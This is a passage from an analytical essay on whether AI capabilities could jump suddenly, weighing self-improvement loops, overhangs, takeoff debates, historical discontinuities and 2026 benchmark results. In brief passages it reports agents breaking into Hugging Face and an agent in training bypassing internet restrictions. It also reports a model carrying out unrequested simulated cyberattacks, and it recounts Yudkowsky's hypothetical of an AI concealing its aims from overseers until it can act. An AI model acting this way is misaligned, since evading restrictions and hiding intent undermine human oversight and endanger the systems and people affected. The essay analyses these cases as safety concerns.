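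METR's comparison could also exaggerate the change, since progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and these may have improved faster than other work. The change is smaller in OpenAI's figures. According to iXBT, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI shows leading models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch's estimate since late 2024. That is 17% faster, but the comparison is rough because the two figures use different versions of the ECI and cover different periods.

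Still, METR's result deserves more weight than the usage figures because it measures the models the research produced. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Because the result went against the team's expectations, it is less likely to reflect wishful thinking. But it shows fast growth rather than a jump, since each year at the doubled pace puts Anthropic only one more year ahead of its old trend.

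### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A company can use AI to double its pace and still depend on a growing supply of people and computers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether progress would keep accelerating if those outside supplies stopped growing. If it would, they call the acceleration self-sustaining. This is a weaker condition than the formula reaching infinity, and the acceleration can stop after a while.

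Their calculation follows an improvement once round the loop and multiplies three responses:

**Loop strength = return to research × capability gained from efficiency × research effort gained from capability**

Each term is a ratio of percentage changes. The return to research is r from the feedback equation. As before, progress accelerates on its own if the product of the terms is greater than 1.

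Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the ECI and calculate that the loop reaches this threshold if one more point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate, from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, that each point gained since coding agents appeared has made research about 9% more productive.

A hypothetical example shows where such a threshold comes from. Suppose r is 1, so each doubling of software efficiency needs twice as much research as the last, and each doubling adds five points to the index. To keep progress from slowing, those five points must double research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15% per point, since 1.15⁵ is about 2. At 9% per point, five points raise productivity by only 54%. The next doubling then takes 1.3 times as long as the last, so progress slows without more people or computers.

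Even a loop this weak makes a large difference while companies keep expanding. In the same example, a company without help from AI would have to double its staff and computers each time efficiency doubled to keep a steady pace. With the loop, it would need only 30% more each time, so the same rate of expansion could eventually support progress about 2.6 times as fast. A company's progress could therefore speed up a lot while the company is still well short of the threshold.

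The 9% estimate is much less certain than the rest of the calculation. It is based on engineers' reports, and METR's trial showed that such reports can be wrong even about whether AI saves time. At 14 points a year, a gain of 9% per point would more than triple research productivity in a year, so the true figure could well be lower. But Cunningham and colleagues found evidence that the gain per point was rising, and they did not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR's later finding makes that possibility harder to dismiss, though it isn't entirely independent evidence, because Cunningham and one of his co-authors also worked on the investigation at Anthropic.

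The loop could also pass the threshold for only a short time. AI is likely to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, where AI can at most double the code's efficiency. If training needs two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI improves only one of them, the total computing power needed can't fall by more than half. They call the result a growth spurt. Progress might speed up sharply for a year and then return to roughly its earlier pace.

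An acceleration might also be limited to particular skills. A system could keep getting better at improving algorithms without improving much at work whose results are slow or difficult to judge. AI research could then speed up while the rest of the economy changed little. METR's estimate is compatible with this, since it covers well-specified tasks.

METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the following 12 months. It wasn't confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

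To estimate the strength of the loop properly, Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They found no data on how much computing power companies use to run these systems. They also want to know what share of technical advances AI produces. OpenAI has partly answered this question. Its staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one researcher who worked on the models' initial training said an agent had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

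## Spare computing power and missing insights

Progress could also jump without AI doing any of the research. Suppose manufacturers kept building faster computers for years while nobody knew how to make them do some kind of thinking well. Whoever found the right method could apply it at once to all the computing power that had built up. Researchers call this unused computing power a hardware overhang, the counterpart of the content overhang discussed earlier.

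The size of the jump depends on how much spare computing power is available. By the estimates given earlier, effective compute has grown about twelvefold a year, so a company that suddenly applied a hundred times as much computing power to a method would gain just under two years of progress.

| Gain in effective compute, all at once | ×10 | ×100 | ×10,000 | ×1 million | ×60 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
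| Years of progress at the recent rate | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 10 |

The same scale applies to a missing insight. A new idea that let developers get the same result with a hundredth of the computing power would also be a hundredfold gain. If developers then used a hundred times as many computers because of the idea, the combined gain would be 10,000-fold. Even that is less than four years of progress, well short of the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts considers rare. But these are years of growth in effective compute, and the usefulness of a system close to some threshold could grow much faster.

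### Why cheap gains get used early

AI Impacts doubts that much computing power would go unused. If extra hardware brings large gains cheaply, developers have a strong incentive to buy it early, so they should already be using a lot of it by the time they reach any level of ability. Anyone who expects such a hardware overhang therefore has to explain why the computers suddenly became useful. A missing insight would explain it, but then the jump would depend on the insight.

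In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky suggests why some cheap gains might stay unused. A slightly worse system may not produce a result exciting enough to persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on a bigger version. Nobody is confident enough to pay for the gain beforehand, even if it looks cheap in hindsight. This was more likely when few companies believed in scaling. Developers are now used to multiplying their computing power every year, so the worry applies mainly to methods that nobody has yet taken seriously.

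### One simple idea

The blog Astral Codex Ten describes the most dramatic form of the missing-insight argument, in which a single key idea turns AI from a "mere brute-force pattern matcher" into something truly intelligent. AI would then go directly from far below human level to human level or beyond.

Some people suspect that intelligence is simple enough for this to happen, and AI Impacts lists three of their reasons. Evolution found intelligence relatively quickly. A large class of other intellectual work may require little beyond the kinds of thinking needed to play Go. And deep learning, the family of methods behind today's language models, may already be the simple idea, needing only more hardware and some adjustment. But this third reason weakens the case for a jump, because if researchers already have the key idea, the remaining work is mostly adding computing power, which would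 normally bring steady progress.

A better algorithm can bring an enormous gain. Sorting a list of *n* items by comparing every item with every other takes roughly *n*² comparisons, while better methods take about *n* × log₂ *n*. The better methods need about a hundredth of the work for a thousand items, and about one fifty-thousandth for a million. Because the advantage grows with the size of the problem, the people with the biggest computers gain most, so an insight and a hardware overhang could reinforce each other.

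If some essential part of intelligence still relied on a method as wasteful as the first sorting method, replacing it could cause a jump. But improvements this large soon run out. No method that works by comparing items can sort every list with far fewer than *n* × log₂ *n* comparisons, so once a method gets close to that limit, a second improvement of that size is impossible. Large improvements are also most likely to remain in problems that few people have worked on, and thousands of people now work on AI.

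AI Impacts adds that people have invented many simple and valuable things, yet large discontinuities are rare, so simplicity alone can't make a jump likely. It would take the argument more seriously if there were strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and evidence that simple inventions tend to cause jumps that its own search had missed. The idea of a missing insight is hard to refute because nobody can examine an insight that nobody has had. For the same reason, it does little to help forecast when a jump would come or how big it would be.

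### One trained system, a million copies

Training a model takes far more computing power than using it, so a company that has just trained a model can immediately run many copies. By the earlier formula, training a model with N weights on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. Writing one token with the finished model takes only about 2 × N, because its weights no longer need correcting. In the time that training took, the same computers could write about 3 × D tokens.

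For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens over three months, that is 45 trillion tokens, or half a trillion a day. At the earlier figure of about 500,000 tokens per research run, the computers could complete about a million runs a day. The true number would be lower, because chips usually work less efficiently when generating one token at a time than when training. Still, it seems the first human-level system would come with a workforce the size of a large city's.

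AI Impacts thinks this argument is confused. Almost every product takes much more effort to develop than to copy, and software is an extreme case. If easy copying caused jumps, jumps would be common. A company that writes a better audio player can put it on millions of machines, but those machines already have a slightly worse one. Similarly, if a million copies of the old AI each finished 45 jobs out of 100, and a million copies of the new one each finish 50, the total work done rises by only 11%.

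If human-level software were released into a world with nothing close to it, it might spread very fast, because it would be much better than whatever most computers were doing. But the software itself would already be a jump. Copying could make that jump bigger, though AI Impacts finds it hard to see how copying could cause one in the first place.

A defender of the argument could reply that the new copies would compete with people, not with older software. The previous system might be slightly too unreliable to replace anyone and the new one just reliable enough, so a million copies would suddenly start doing people's jobs. AI Impacts answers that people differ in skill and machines do better at some tasks than others, so AI overtakes different people at different times. AI Impacts would reconsider if human ability turned out to vary very little on some important measure.

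### Christiano's general argument

Most of these replies rely on the idea that a slightly worse version comes first. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018) turns this idea into a general argument for gradual progress. It argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds the real one. That system would bring almost as much economic growth and military power as its successor, so the most powerful systems would arrive in a world that weaker ones had already transformed.

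The argument depends largely on how many teams are working on AI. If there is only one, its next system may be far better than its last, but with twenty teams each trying to sell the best system they can build, one will probably release something in between.

Christiano calls this path a "slow takeoff", which he defines as world output doubling within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, several times the usual 3%, so his slow takeoff would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards. In a fast takeoff, as he describes it, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

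Grace published AI Impacts' collection of arguments on the same day as Christiano's essay. She wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018) that she didn't find any of the arguments for a jump very compelling yet, but she suspected that she was missing something because many people who had thought about the subject disagreed.

Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful system has a precursor, but argues that nearly the same technology can have a very different effect. A system with 19 of the 20 crucial insights might have far less than 95% of the ability of a system with all 20. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. He says that no earlier cryptocurrency with all but one of Bitcoin's ideas carried a tenth as many transactions.

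An AI's surroundings can also create thresholds. Yudkowsky imagines an AI with harmful aims that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from the people running it. It does nothing, because they would catch it. If it could hide everything, it would act. Its behaviour can therefore change suddenly even if its ability to hide grew smoothly, perhaps within hours.

Yudkowsky also expects Christiano's economic test to fail even if AI improves steadily, because he thinks regulations and slow institutions would keep most of AI's abilities out of the economy. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes most of the time. He therefore expects world output to stay on its old trend until an extremely powerful AI bypasses these obstacles. If he is right, steady economic growth would be poor evidence that AI was changing slowly.

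Yudkowsky uses his examples only to argue that Christiano's conclusion doesn't follow automatically. They do show that, but they don't show that jumps are likely. Christiano's case is strongest where people will pay for partial success. Customers have paid for language models at many levels of ability, which gives developers a reason to sell each improvement. His case is much weaker for abilities that nobody would buy in a half-working form, such as a plane's ability to take off, or that a system has reasons to conceal.

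### The first reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first reasoning models. They are the closest recent case to an insight putting spare computing power to use. Capable language models and the computers to run them already existed, and developers had been using only a tiny share of their training compute for reinforcement learning, the method behind the new models.

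The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 130.0 to 135.9 in twelve weeks. These scores come from an Epoch AI analysis, announced in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), of how long each model led the index. How many years of earlier progress the 5.9-point rise represents depends on which earlier rate is used.

| Earlier rate | Points a year | Size of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's trend before April 2024 | about 8 | 9 months |
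| Rise between record holders, March 2023 to April 2024 | about 1.3 | 4.5 years |

The first rate comes from Epoch AI, which extended its data back to December 2021 but warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The second comes from a later Epoch AI table, in which the record rose only from 126.2, for GPT-4, to 127.6, for GPT-4 Turbo 13 months later. An earlier edition of that table gives almost the same rate.

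So the choice of baseline changes the answer sixfold. After subtracting the twelve weeks of ordinary progress expected anyway, the excess is about six months at the first rate and a little over four years at the second. The slower rate is less reliable because it starts right after GPT-4, itself a large advance, and covers little except the lull that followed. That lull had also ended before the reasoning models appeared, since the record rose by 2.4 points between April and June 2024.

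The scores are uncertain too, but the step stays under ten years throughout Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-preview, which runs from 132.2 to 139.3. Across that interval, the step is three to 14 months at the faster rate, and from less than two years to seven years at the slower one. The same table puts o1-mini slightly higher than o1-preview, at 136.6, which would make the step about ten months at the faster rate or five years at the slower one.

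Developers kept improving older kinds of model, which provides a separate check. A new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.3 that October, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reached 137.6 in February 2025, higher than both of the first reasoning models. Reasoning therefore brought those scores forward by about five and a half months, close to the six-month excess from the faster baseline. The agreement is only rough, because the later models' developers may have borrowed some of the new training methods.

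Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible growth curves on four measures of AI capability, testing how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best description was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. In that description, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, however, so it is unclear from the data how much of the change was a jump.

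Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks on which models get five attempts and no outside tools. It had only about a year of earlier results for that test, so it could have missed a change. But the other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and the new training methods may have helped much less elsewhere.

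If the new method had only released a fixed stock of spare computing power, progress should have jumped and then returned to its earlier pace. Ord thought that at least one company had used up most of the spare room for reinforcement learning by July 2025, ten months after o1-preview. Yet Epoch AI finds that the record kept rising by about 14 points a year into the summer of 2026, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The insight seems to have kept improving AI well after the first easy gains.

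The record also fits Christiano's picture of many teams working on similar ideas. Chain-of-thought prompting, used since 2022 to get models to write out their reasoning, was an obvious weaker version of the idea. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that scored 139.7 on the index, more than o1-preview and less than the full o1, which OpenAI had released in December. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, o1 led the index for just over three months, and the median leader since GPT-4 has led for about seven weeks. A company that finds an important idea first may have only a few months to benefit from it alone.

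### Whether a pause stores up a jump

A pause in training new models could also create an overhang if chips and ideas kept piling up in the meantime. When training resumed, the first new model could be much more powerful than the last one, and people would have had no chance to learn from systems in between. Some critics of a coordinated pause think it would make AI less safe for this reason.

| Length of pause | 2 weeks | 6 months | 2 years | 5 years |
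|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available compute, if it keeps growing fourfold a year | ×1.05 | ×2 | ×16 | ×1,000 |
| Available compute, if growth slows to twofold a year | ×1.03 | ×1.4 | ×4 | ×32 |

Even in the first row, where chips and ideas keep improving at their full pace, the first model after a six-month pause could at best match what developers would have had by then without pausing. People would see half a year of progress at once. Similarly, a ten-year jump would take a pause of about ten years.

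Most pauses would store less than that, because a lot of effort can't be saved for later. A chip that stands idle today can't do twice as much tomorrow. Researchers who can't train models also learn less about which ideas work, and companies that can't use new chips have less reason to order them. However, a pause that stops only the largest training runs would let researchers collect improvements from smaller experiments and apply them all at once later.

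OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were short or partial. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused for two weeks its reinforcement learning on models intended for release, as Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Two weeks of growth would add only about 5% to computing power. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after the large run restarted, too soon for the run to have contributed much to the model.

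A second pause followed in September, when an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. The same month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

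OpenAI has since described who came up with the ideas behind a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so development evidently continued in some form, though that doesn't show when the paused training restarted or how much of it did. OpenAI's researchers were also using their agents far more in October than in August, so they could keep working on new methods. If the company skips a release and releases only the next model, its customers will see a bigger improvement than its staff did.

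One company's pause, though, creates very little overhang across the industry, because the best available system depends on every developer, not just OpenAI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the September incident. A long pause by all the leading companies would be a better test of the overhang argument, because nobody would be releasing the systems in between. Even then, developers could restart with a modest increase in computing power and test each model before training a larger one, although that would be hard for a company that feared its rivals were about to use everything they had saved.

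## Precedents: human evolution, past technologies and AI's own record

Nobody has yet seen an AI reach human level, so people on both sides of the debate also argue from precedents. One is human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only about six or seven million years ago, and a human brain is just three to four times as big as a chimpanzee's. Yet humans have travelled to the Moon, while chimpanzees have only simple tools, such as sticks for catching termites. If such a small biological change made such a large difference, a modest improvement to an AI might do the same.

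### What the fossils suggest

Yudkowsky uses this history to ask whether each further gain in intelligence was harder for evolution to produce. About 3.2 million years separate Australopithecus, an early relative of humans, from Homo erectus, and about 1.8 million separate Homo erectus from modern humans. If the second step had been ten times as hard as the first, it should have taken about 32 million years. He accepts that someone could choose three examples to fit the argument, but brain size over the whole period also seems to have grown at a steady or slightly rising pace.

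Yudkowsky finds a second clue in the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, natural selection would have kept the energy saving and favored smaller brains, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough spends less on electricity when bulbs become more efficient. Instead, brains grew. Yudkowsky concludes that bigger brains did think better and that better thinking still gave an evolutionary advantage, though he says we can't tell from the fossils how large it was.

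If early humans competed more and more by outwitting one another, selection for intelligence may have grown stronger, and brains could have improved steadily despite steeply diminishing returns. Yudkowsky answers with two formulas from population genetics. A new mutation that raises its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction *s* has roughly a 2*s* chance of spreading to the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size.

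In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1% reproductive advantage has a 2% chance of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 1,800 generations, or 46,000 years. With a 0.1% advantage, the chance falls to 0.2% and the time rises to 460,000 years. If each improvement to the brain had been much less valuable than the last, its evolution would have almost stopped. But as Yudkowsky acknowledges, reproductive success is not the same as intelligence. If everyone preferred the cleverest mate available, a tiny improvement in intelligence could bring a large reproductive advantage.

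The fossils are moderate evidence against the view that intelligence gets exponentially harder to improve. They support the case for rapid AI self-improvement later on more than the case for a sudden jump, since brains grew steadily for five million years. If there was a jump, it was in what people achieved with their brains.

Yudkowsky has also long argued that people overestimate the gap between a dull person and a brilliant one because they compare people only with each other. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, the two are almost side by side, since their brains share the same design. John von Neumann, often called the cleverest person of his time, did not have a brain that looked much larger than average. An AI that improved steadily might therefore seem hopeless for years, then go from dull to brilliant so fast that hardly anyone noticed the stages in between.

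The argument is plausible for brain design, but we can't use it to predict how long AI will take to cross the human range at any particular task. Chess programs took decades to cross it, even though the brains of amateurs and champions may be nearly identical. Mac Hack entered tournaments against amateurs in 1967, and thirty years passed before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

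### What evolution was selecting for

AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, not for scientific ability, and by that standard it's unclear that humans were exceptionally far ahead of their relatives. A designer aiming for human-like achievements could probably have made something with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was like a person but somewhat less capable. AI developers aim for useful work and test for it constantly, so they should come across these intermediate systems.

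This reply is strong for abilities that developers deliberately train and measure, but weaker for abilities that arise as by-products. Language models start by learning to predict text, and an ability that nobody has trained or tested for could still appear much as science did in humans, because a system built for one purpose turns out to be good at another.

### Knowledge that builds up

Another reply is that the credit belongs to culture. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better. Yudkowsky points out that any share of the credit for the Moon landing that goes to writing or a large population can't also go to bigger brains. Culture probably deserves a large share, because our species is about 300,000 years old but began farming only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. Genetic change may have sped up after farming began, although Yudkowsky notes that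 much of it may have involved traits such as the ability to digest milk.

A simple example shows how culture could produce a threshold. Suppose each generation makes one discovery and passes on a fixed share of what it knows. If children learn half of what their parents knew, the stock of knowledge levels off at two discoveries. If they learn 90%, it levels off at ten, and if they learn 99%, at a hundred. If nothing is lost, it grows without limit. Slightly better language could therefore multiply what a group knows, even if nobody gets better at making discoveries. At 99%, the stock takes several thousand years to build up, which is sudden by evolutionary standards but too slow for anyone living through it to notice.

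Culture therefore moves the threshold from individual intelligence to the ability to pass knowledge on. Language models already get much of the benefit of that ability by learning from the written record. The closest future equivalent to crossing that threshold may be a system whose copies share everything they learn at work, and the early signs are that this sharing will arrive in stages.

### A large primate brain

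*The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, reports that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected of a primate brain that size. She and her colleagues had developed a way to dissolve brain tissue and count the cell nuclei left in the liquid. The number of neurons rises in proportion to brain mass among primates but more slowly among rodents, so a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing about 35 kilograms.

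Her result makes it less likely that humans owe their success to an entirely new organ, and so harder to use evolution as evidence for a single missing insight in AI. But counting neurons reveals little about how they are connected. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in better algorithms. An organ's size can evolve quickly, so if a fourfold larger brain had been enough, humans would probably have appeared much sooner.

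He also has an explanation for the similar anatomy. A mutation that helps only in combination with another can't spread until the other is common, so evolution builds complicated new parts slowly. A few hundred thousand generations would allow many small adjustments, but not a new kind of brain.

If brain size alone explains the difference between chimpanzees and humans, the precedent is less alarming than it first seems. By the unofficial estimate given earlier, GPT-4 has more than a thousand times as many weights as GPT-2, which is about five fourfold increases in a row. The models improved greatly over those four years, but no single fourfold increase produced a jump like the one supposed to have separated humans from chimpanzees. Weights are not neurons, so the comparison is loose, but anyone who expects the next fourfold increase to produce such a jump needs a reason beyond brain size.

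### Jumps in the history of technology

Technology provides more precedents than human evolution, which happened only once. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* collected 21 possible cases of sudden progress and examined 38 related trends. It classed jumps equal to 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate as moderate, and those equal to at least 100 years as large.

AI Impacts found 88 jumps of ten years or more, 39 of them large. Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump, and 15 had a large one. AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of this size when it first described them as rare, so the fuller search found many more than its earlier work would suggest.

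A stricter count in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found only ten events that abruptly and clearly brought more than a century of progress on some measure. The same event can produce jumps in several trends, and some apparent jumps depend heavily on how one draws the earlier trend. For the world's longest bridge spans, AI Impacts (2015) found eight jumps of more than ten years' progress, but only five remained after slight changes to the extrapolation.

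The same source lists six jumps in the speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic:

| Year | Means of crossing | Speed in knots | Years of earlier progress gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Columbus's second voyage | 5.8 | 1,465 |
| 1884 | Steamship *Oregon* | 18.6 | 10 |
| 1919 | First World War bomber | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor aircraft | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation aircraft | 288 | 25 |
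| 1957 | R-7 missile | about 10,000 | about 500 |

The figure for Columbus means little, because so few people had made the crossing before him. The later rows show that the size of a jump depends strongly on the pace of progress before it. The Constellation was 114 knots faster than the Condor, a gain of more than the bomber's entire speed. Yet that gain counts as only 25 years of progress, against the bomber's 351, because by 1945 aircraft had been getting faster for decades.

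The jumps in message speed were even larger. AI Impacts estimates that the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, brought 2,085 years of progress in how fast a short message could cross the ocean. Until then, a message could travel no faster than a ship. The cable failed within weeks, and AI Impacts counts its 1866 successor as a second jump, of 1,335 years.

All of these inventions had predecessors that the measure left out, because it counted a technology only once it could reach all the way across. Aeroplanes had been flying since 1903. The German V-2 rocket reached more than 3,000 knots in 1944, though it could travel only about 200 miles. Telegraphs had worked on land since the 1840s, and a cable had crossed the English Channel in 1851. Anyone following the range of aircraft and rockets, or the length of undersea cables, could have seen the jumps coming.

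The jumps were still real. A merchant in New York who could suddenly get prices from London in minutes instead of days had an advantage over one who could not. But these cases suggest a particular way AI could surprise people. A method could improve for years on tasks that few people care about, then become just good enough for one that matters.

### Which cases and which measures

AI Impacts' survey result can't be used directly as a probability for AI. The researchers looked for cases that might be discontinuous, so they probably found a higher share of trends with jumps than a random sample would contain. *A prior for technological discontinuities* compares their result, that 32% of trends had at least one large and clear jump, with a second survey that found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. That share falls to 8% if only a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter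 test, as the second survey's author assumed in a reply to a critic. The critic also disputed how the author had sorted the cases, and different judges could well produce different numbers.

These percentages cover the whole history of each trend, often centuries. If the typical record is 200 years long and jumps are equally likely at any time, a 32% chance over the whole period is about 2% in any decade, and an 8% chance is about 0.4%.

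But people follow many measures of AI at once, and the one that makes the news is usually the one where progress was most surprising. If each of 50 independent measures had a 2% chance of a large jump over the next decade, the chance of at least one jump would be about 64%. It can therefore be sensible to expect a large jump on some AI test and also to bet against one on any test named beforehand. Real measures of AI tend to rise together, which would lower the 64%, but a jump on some test would still be more likely than a jump on a particular one.

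Whether the development of nuclear weapons looks sudden can depend on what is measured. In the discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant thought it a mistake to attribute the bomb's sudden arrival entirely to the physics of a chain reaction. Much of the technical progress was in making enough uranium and plutonium, which required a gradual build-up of production. Another participant objected to explaining away a historical discontinuity by choosing a time window and a measure to fit a narrative.

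It is fair to object that whether nuclear weapons were a sudden jump depends on the measure. Explosive power per kilogram leapt in 1945, while the production of bomb material rose over several years. However, that production was secret, so the gradual rise gave the people of Hiroshima no more warning than a sudden jump would have. The same could be true of AI systems that a company develops and uses internally before releasing them.

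### New tests, new problems and old trends

Several AI results of 2026 look like jumps of this kind. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without special training. When the test appeared in March 2026, the highest score by a leading AI model was 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

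The size of this jump can't be calculated in the usual way because there was no earlier trend. A straight line through the March and July scores gives about 40% for September, so Astra's score came about three months early. But a percentage can't rise in a straight line for ever, so it might be better to extrapolate the odds, which are the percentage scored divided by the percentage missed. The odds rose about 86-fold from March to July. If they had kept growing at that rate, the September score would have been in the sixties, as Astra's was.

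So the same three scores show either a three-month jump or no jump, depending on the curve used, and a record of less than six months is too short to show which curve is right. As with AlphaZero, the amount of earlier effort also matters. Once a new test is published, developers can start working on the weaknesses it exposes, so rapid early gains may partly reflect that new attention.

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. That harness used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model sees as it works. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. A chart running from 0.50% in March to 99.9% in September would show the combined effect of a better model and a better harness.

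FrontierMath has a longer record, but its problems changed during that time. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI had revised the set that June, when it addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

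Correcting wrong official answers can raise a score, because correct solutions no longer count as failures, but it can't explain much of this rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a score of 5% would have meant solving less than 9% of the rest. The improvement is therefore real and very large. But two scores 14 months apart on different sets of problems aren't enough to tell whether it came in a jump or through many smaller steps.

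An important jump should show up in more than one test, so it helps to look at a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the leading score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, only slightly faster than the earlier rate of 14. An average can hide a jump in one narrow skill, but these figures don't suggest that AI as a whole jumped in September.

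The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has reported a better candidate for a true break in trend. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that two 2026 models did better on cybersecurity tasks than the institute's earlier trends predicted. Because the trends were fitted before the results came in, this comparison is closer to the ones AI Impacts made for ships and bridges.

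Two results above the trend line could mean that the models are unusually good at these particular tasks, that the line is too shallow, or that progress has accelerated. Results from later models should help show whether this was a one-off gain or the start of faster growth.

Such a steep trend also makes the ten-year standard almost meaningless. The institute estimated that the 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks was doubling every 4.2 months. If cyber ability grew at the same pace, a one-year jump would mean handling tasks about seven times as long as expected. A ten-year jump would mean tasks about 400 million times as long. A model expected to handle one-hour tasks would instead handle tasks that take 200,000 working years, and nobody could build a test for that. A one-year jump may be the largest that anyone could measure, and it could matter a great deal to people defending computer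 networks.

*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports a later result from the institute. Astra, tested before its release and without OpenAI's cyber filters, completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a serious safety finding, but the rate depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, so the increase doesn't measure a jump in ability.

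The first reasoning models in 2024 are still the clearest candidate for a break from an earlier trend in general capability, and even that step was probably equal to months or a few years of progress at the earlier rate.

### The proofs of November 2026

The year's biggest surprise came in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a large number *x*. The error in the best estimate grows roughly like *x*^θ. The hypothesis implies that θ (theta) is ½, the smallest possible value. Until the autumn of 2026, nobody had proved that θ was below 1.

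Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in it. Dozens of people had compiled the code successfully, and two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than an easier one. Several independently written programs had also accepted the proof, so an error would have to go undetected by all of these checks.

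The proof's length turned out to be a poor guide to the difficulty. Alpöge had said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he later admitted he was joking. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November his colleagues at Anthropic published a version with about 76,000 lines of code, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Independent checks of the shorter proof also found no errors. A 265-page explanation for human readers was still incomplete.

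The proof therefore appears to be correct, but mathematicians don't yet understand it well. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance". The institute offers a million dollars for solving each of seven problems, including this one. It hasn't yet awarded the prize, because its rules require broad acceptance based on understanding as well as correctness, and it intends to take its time.

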